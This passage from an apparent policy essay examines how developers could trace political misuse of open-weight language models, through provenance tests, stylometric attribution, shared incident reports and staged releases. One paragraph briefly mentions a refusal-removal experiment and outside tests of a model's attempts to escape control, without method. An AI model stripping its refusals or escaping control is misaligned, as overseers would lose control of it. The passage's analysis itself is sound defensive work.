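Kuditipudi and colleagues found a way around part of this problem in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). A model tends to remember text from late in its training slightly better than text from the beginning. If the developer shuffled the training data at random, only that model and its descendants should show this pattern for that order. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, an unrelated model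 would have had around a 1 in 100 million chance or lower of matching the order so closely.

They also tried to identify a model from its text alone. When they could repeat the last part of the training with the data in a different order, they needed only a few hundred tokens. A second method, which requires less computation because it involves no retraining, needed several hundred thousand. A network that published 6,000 articles of 1,000 tokens a day would produce that many in a couple of hours. Meta knows the order of its own training data, so it might be able to check whether CopyCop's articles came from Llama 3. Recorded Future had to judge this from the cutoff date given in a model's output, which is unreliable evidence. The experiments did not involve Llama, so the methods would need to be tested on it first.

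Inspectors who can obtain the weights have an easier job. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests, which need little computation, of whether two models were trained independently. An auditor could use one to find out whether three military contractors had built their systems on the same free model. The tests work better on a model derived from one parent than on a blend of several, and mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons.

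### Guessing the model from its style

Each model's writing also has distinctive traits that nobody added deliberately. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on texts by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new texts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The differences between models remained after another model had reworded, translated or summarised the texts.

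This is impressive, but the classifier was choosing from five known models. It would still attribute an article by a sixth model, or by a person, to one of those five. A Llama model fine-tuned on Russian news agency articles would be a difficult case, because the fine-tuning was meant to change its writing style.

An accuracy of 97% also produces many false attributions when few of the articles come from the model of interest. Suppose the five models wrote a million articles, 10,000 of which came from DeepSeek. The classifier would correctly label about 9,700 of these. It would also mislabel about 30,000 of the others and, if it spread those errors evenly, attribute about 7,400 of them to DeepSeek. Only about 57% of the articles it attributed to DeepSeek would have come from that model.

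Asking a model to identify itself is also unreliable. When Censys questioned the exposed servers it had found, the most common group of answers, about 9%, identified the model as DeepSeek-R1, which is plausible. But one server's reply identified its model as ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, which OpenAI has never released for download. That reply might have come from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss or from a model trained on ChatGPT's output.

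Writing style can support other evidence. DFRLab, for example, used stray Chinese characters in an Armenian article this way. Style can suggest which model wrote a text but not who ran the model, and it can't show whether the text came from a police force's private copy of DeepSeek or from the public app.

### Learning from other people's records

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for indirect signals in abuse of comparable closed services, the modified versions that people publish, and warnings and incident reports shared with others.

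Misuse of closed services is a guide to misuse of open-weight models only if people misuse both in much the same way. The Chinese police case shows how this inference can go wrong. If DeepSeek had tried to infer the misuse of its own model from that user's ChatGPT requests, which were mostly for help with status reports, it might have concluded that the police mainly wanted help with editing. It would have learned about the rest of the work only because the reports happened to describe it. This method can show a trend, but a biased one, because the people who get caught on closed services are the less careful ones.

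A developer that monitors published versions of its model can find a dangerous one soon after someone uploads it. If someone uploaded a version of GLM-5.3 that was unusually good at judging political loyalty, Z.AI could find it, test it and warn others. But a security service that has trained such a model has no reason to upload it, so Z.AI would mostly see versions made by hobbyists, researchers and people who want fewer refusals.

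Incident reports are more promising because each organisation in the network has information the others lack. In August 2026 the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The developers of those tools might have had no other way to learn of the attack. A shared report can also help identify a person if one participant has account records, as when Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a Russian operation in African newspapers. Without such records, the report may identify the model and the victim but not the attacker. Reports also usually arrive after the harm has begun.

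### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

A developer can also try to learn how people will use a model before releasing its weights. In August 2026 Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities, while vetted security partners tested it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking.

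While access is limited, the developer can know who is using the model, but vetted security companies are the users least likely to misuse it. Thinking Machines proposes a longer sequence, in which a company gives access first to defenders and safety researchers, then to the public through a monitored service, and releases the weights only if the evidence supports it. The public stage is the useful one for learning about political abuse, because anyone can sign up, including a propaganda office.

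A patient propaganda office would wait out a two-week trial, since it loses almost nothing by using last year's model until the weights are public. Less patient ones may still reveal themselves, as the police user did by choosing ChatGPT when local models were available. But investigators need time to recognise patterns, and a two-week trial could easily end before they do. OpenAI's investigators were documenting the campaign against Sanae Takaichi about six weeks after the user first asked for help with it. A developer can use staged release to identify the person behind an individual account, but can only forecast what people will do once the weights are public, based on what the early users tried.

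The forecast may not affect the release either. Thinking Machines released Inkling after its own tests, an experiment in removing the model's refusals, and checks by four outside organisations. The outside checks covered general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and attempts by the model to escape control, but did not include repression as a separate category. The company mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. By that standard, a developer would rarely hold back a model because it was good at sorting dissidents' posts, since people can already download many others that do this well.

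A developer could permanently keep some view of how its model is used by releasing only part of the model and running the rest on its own servers. Users would have to connect to those servers to generate text, so the developer would at least know when and how much each customer used the model. Casper and colleagues describe this as a possible step before full release, but the constant communication makes the model slower, and researchers don't yet know how easily users could reconstruct the missing part. A security service would have little reason to accept such a model while complete ones are available for free.
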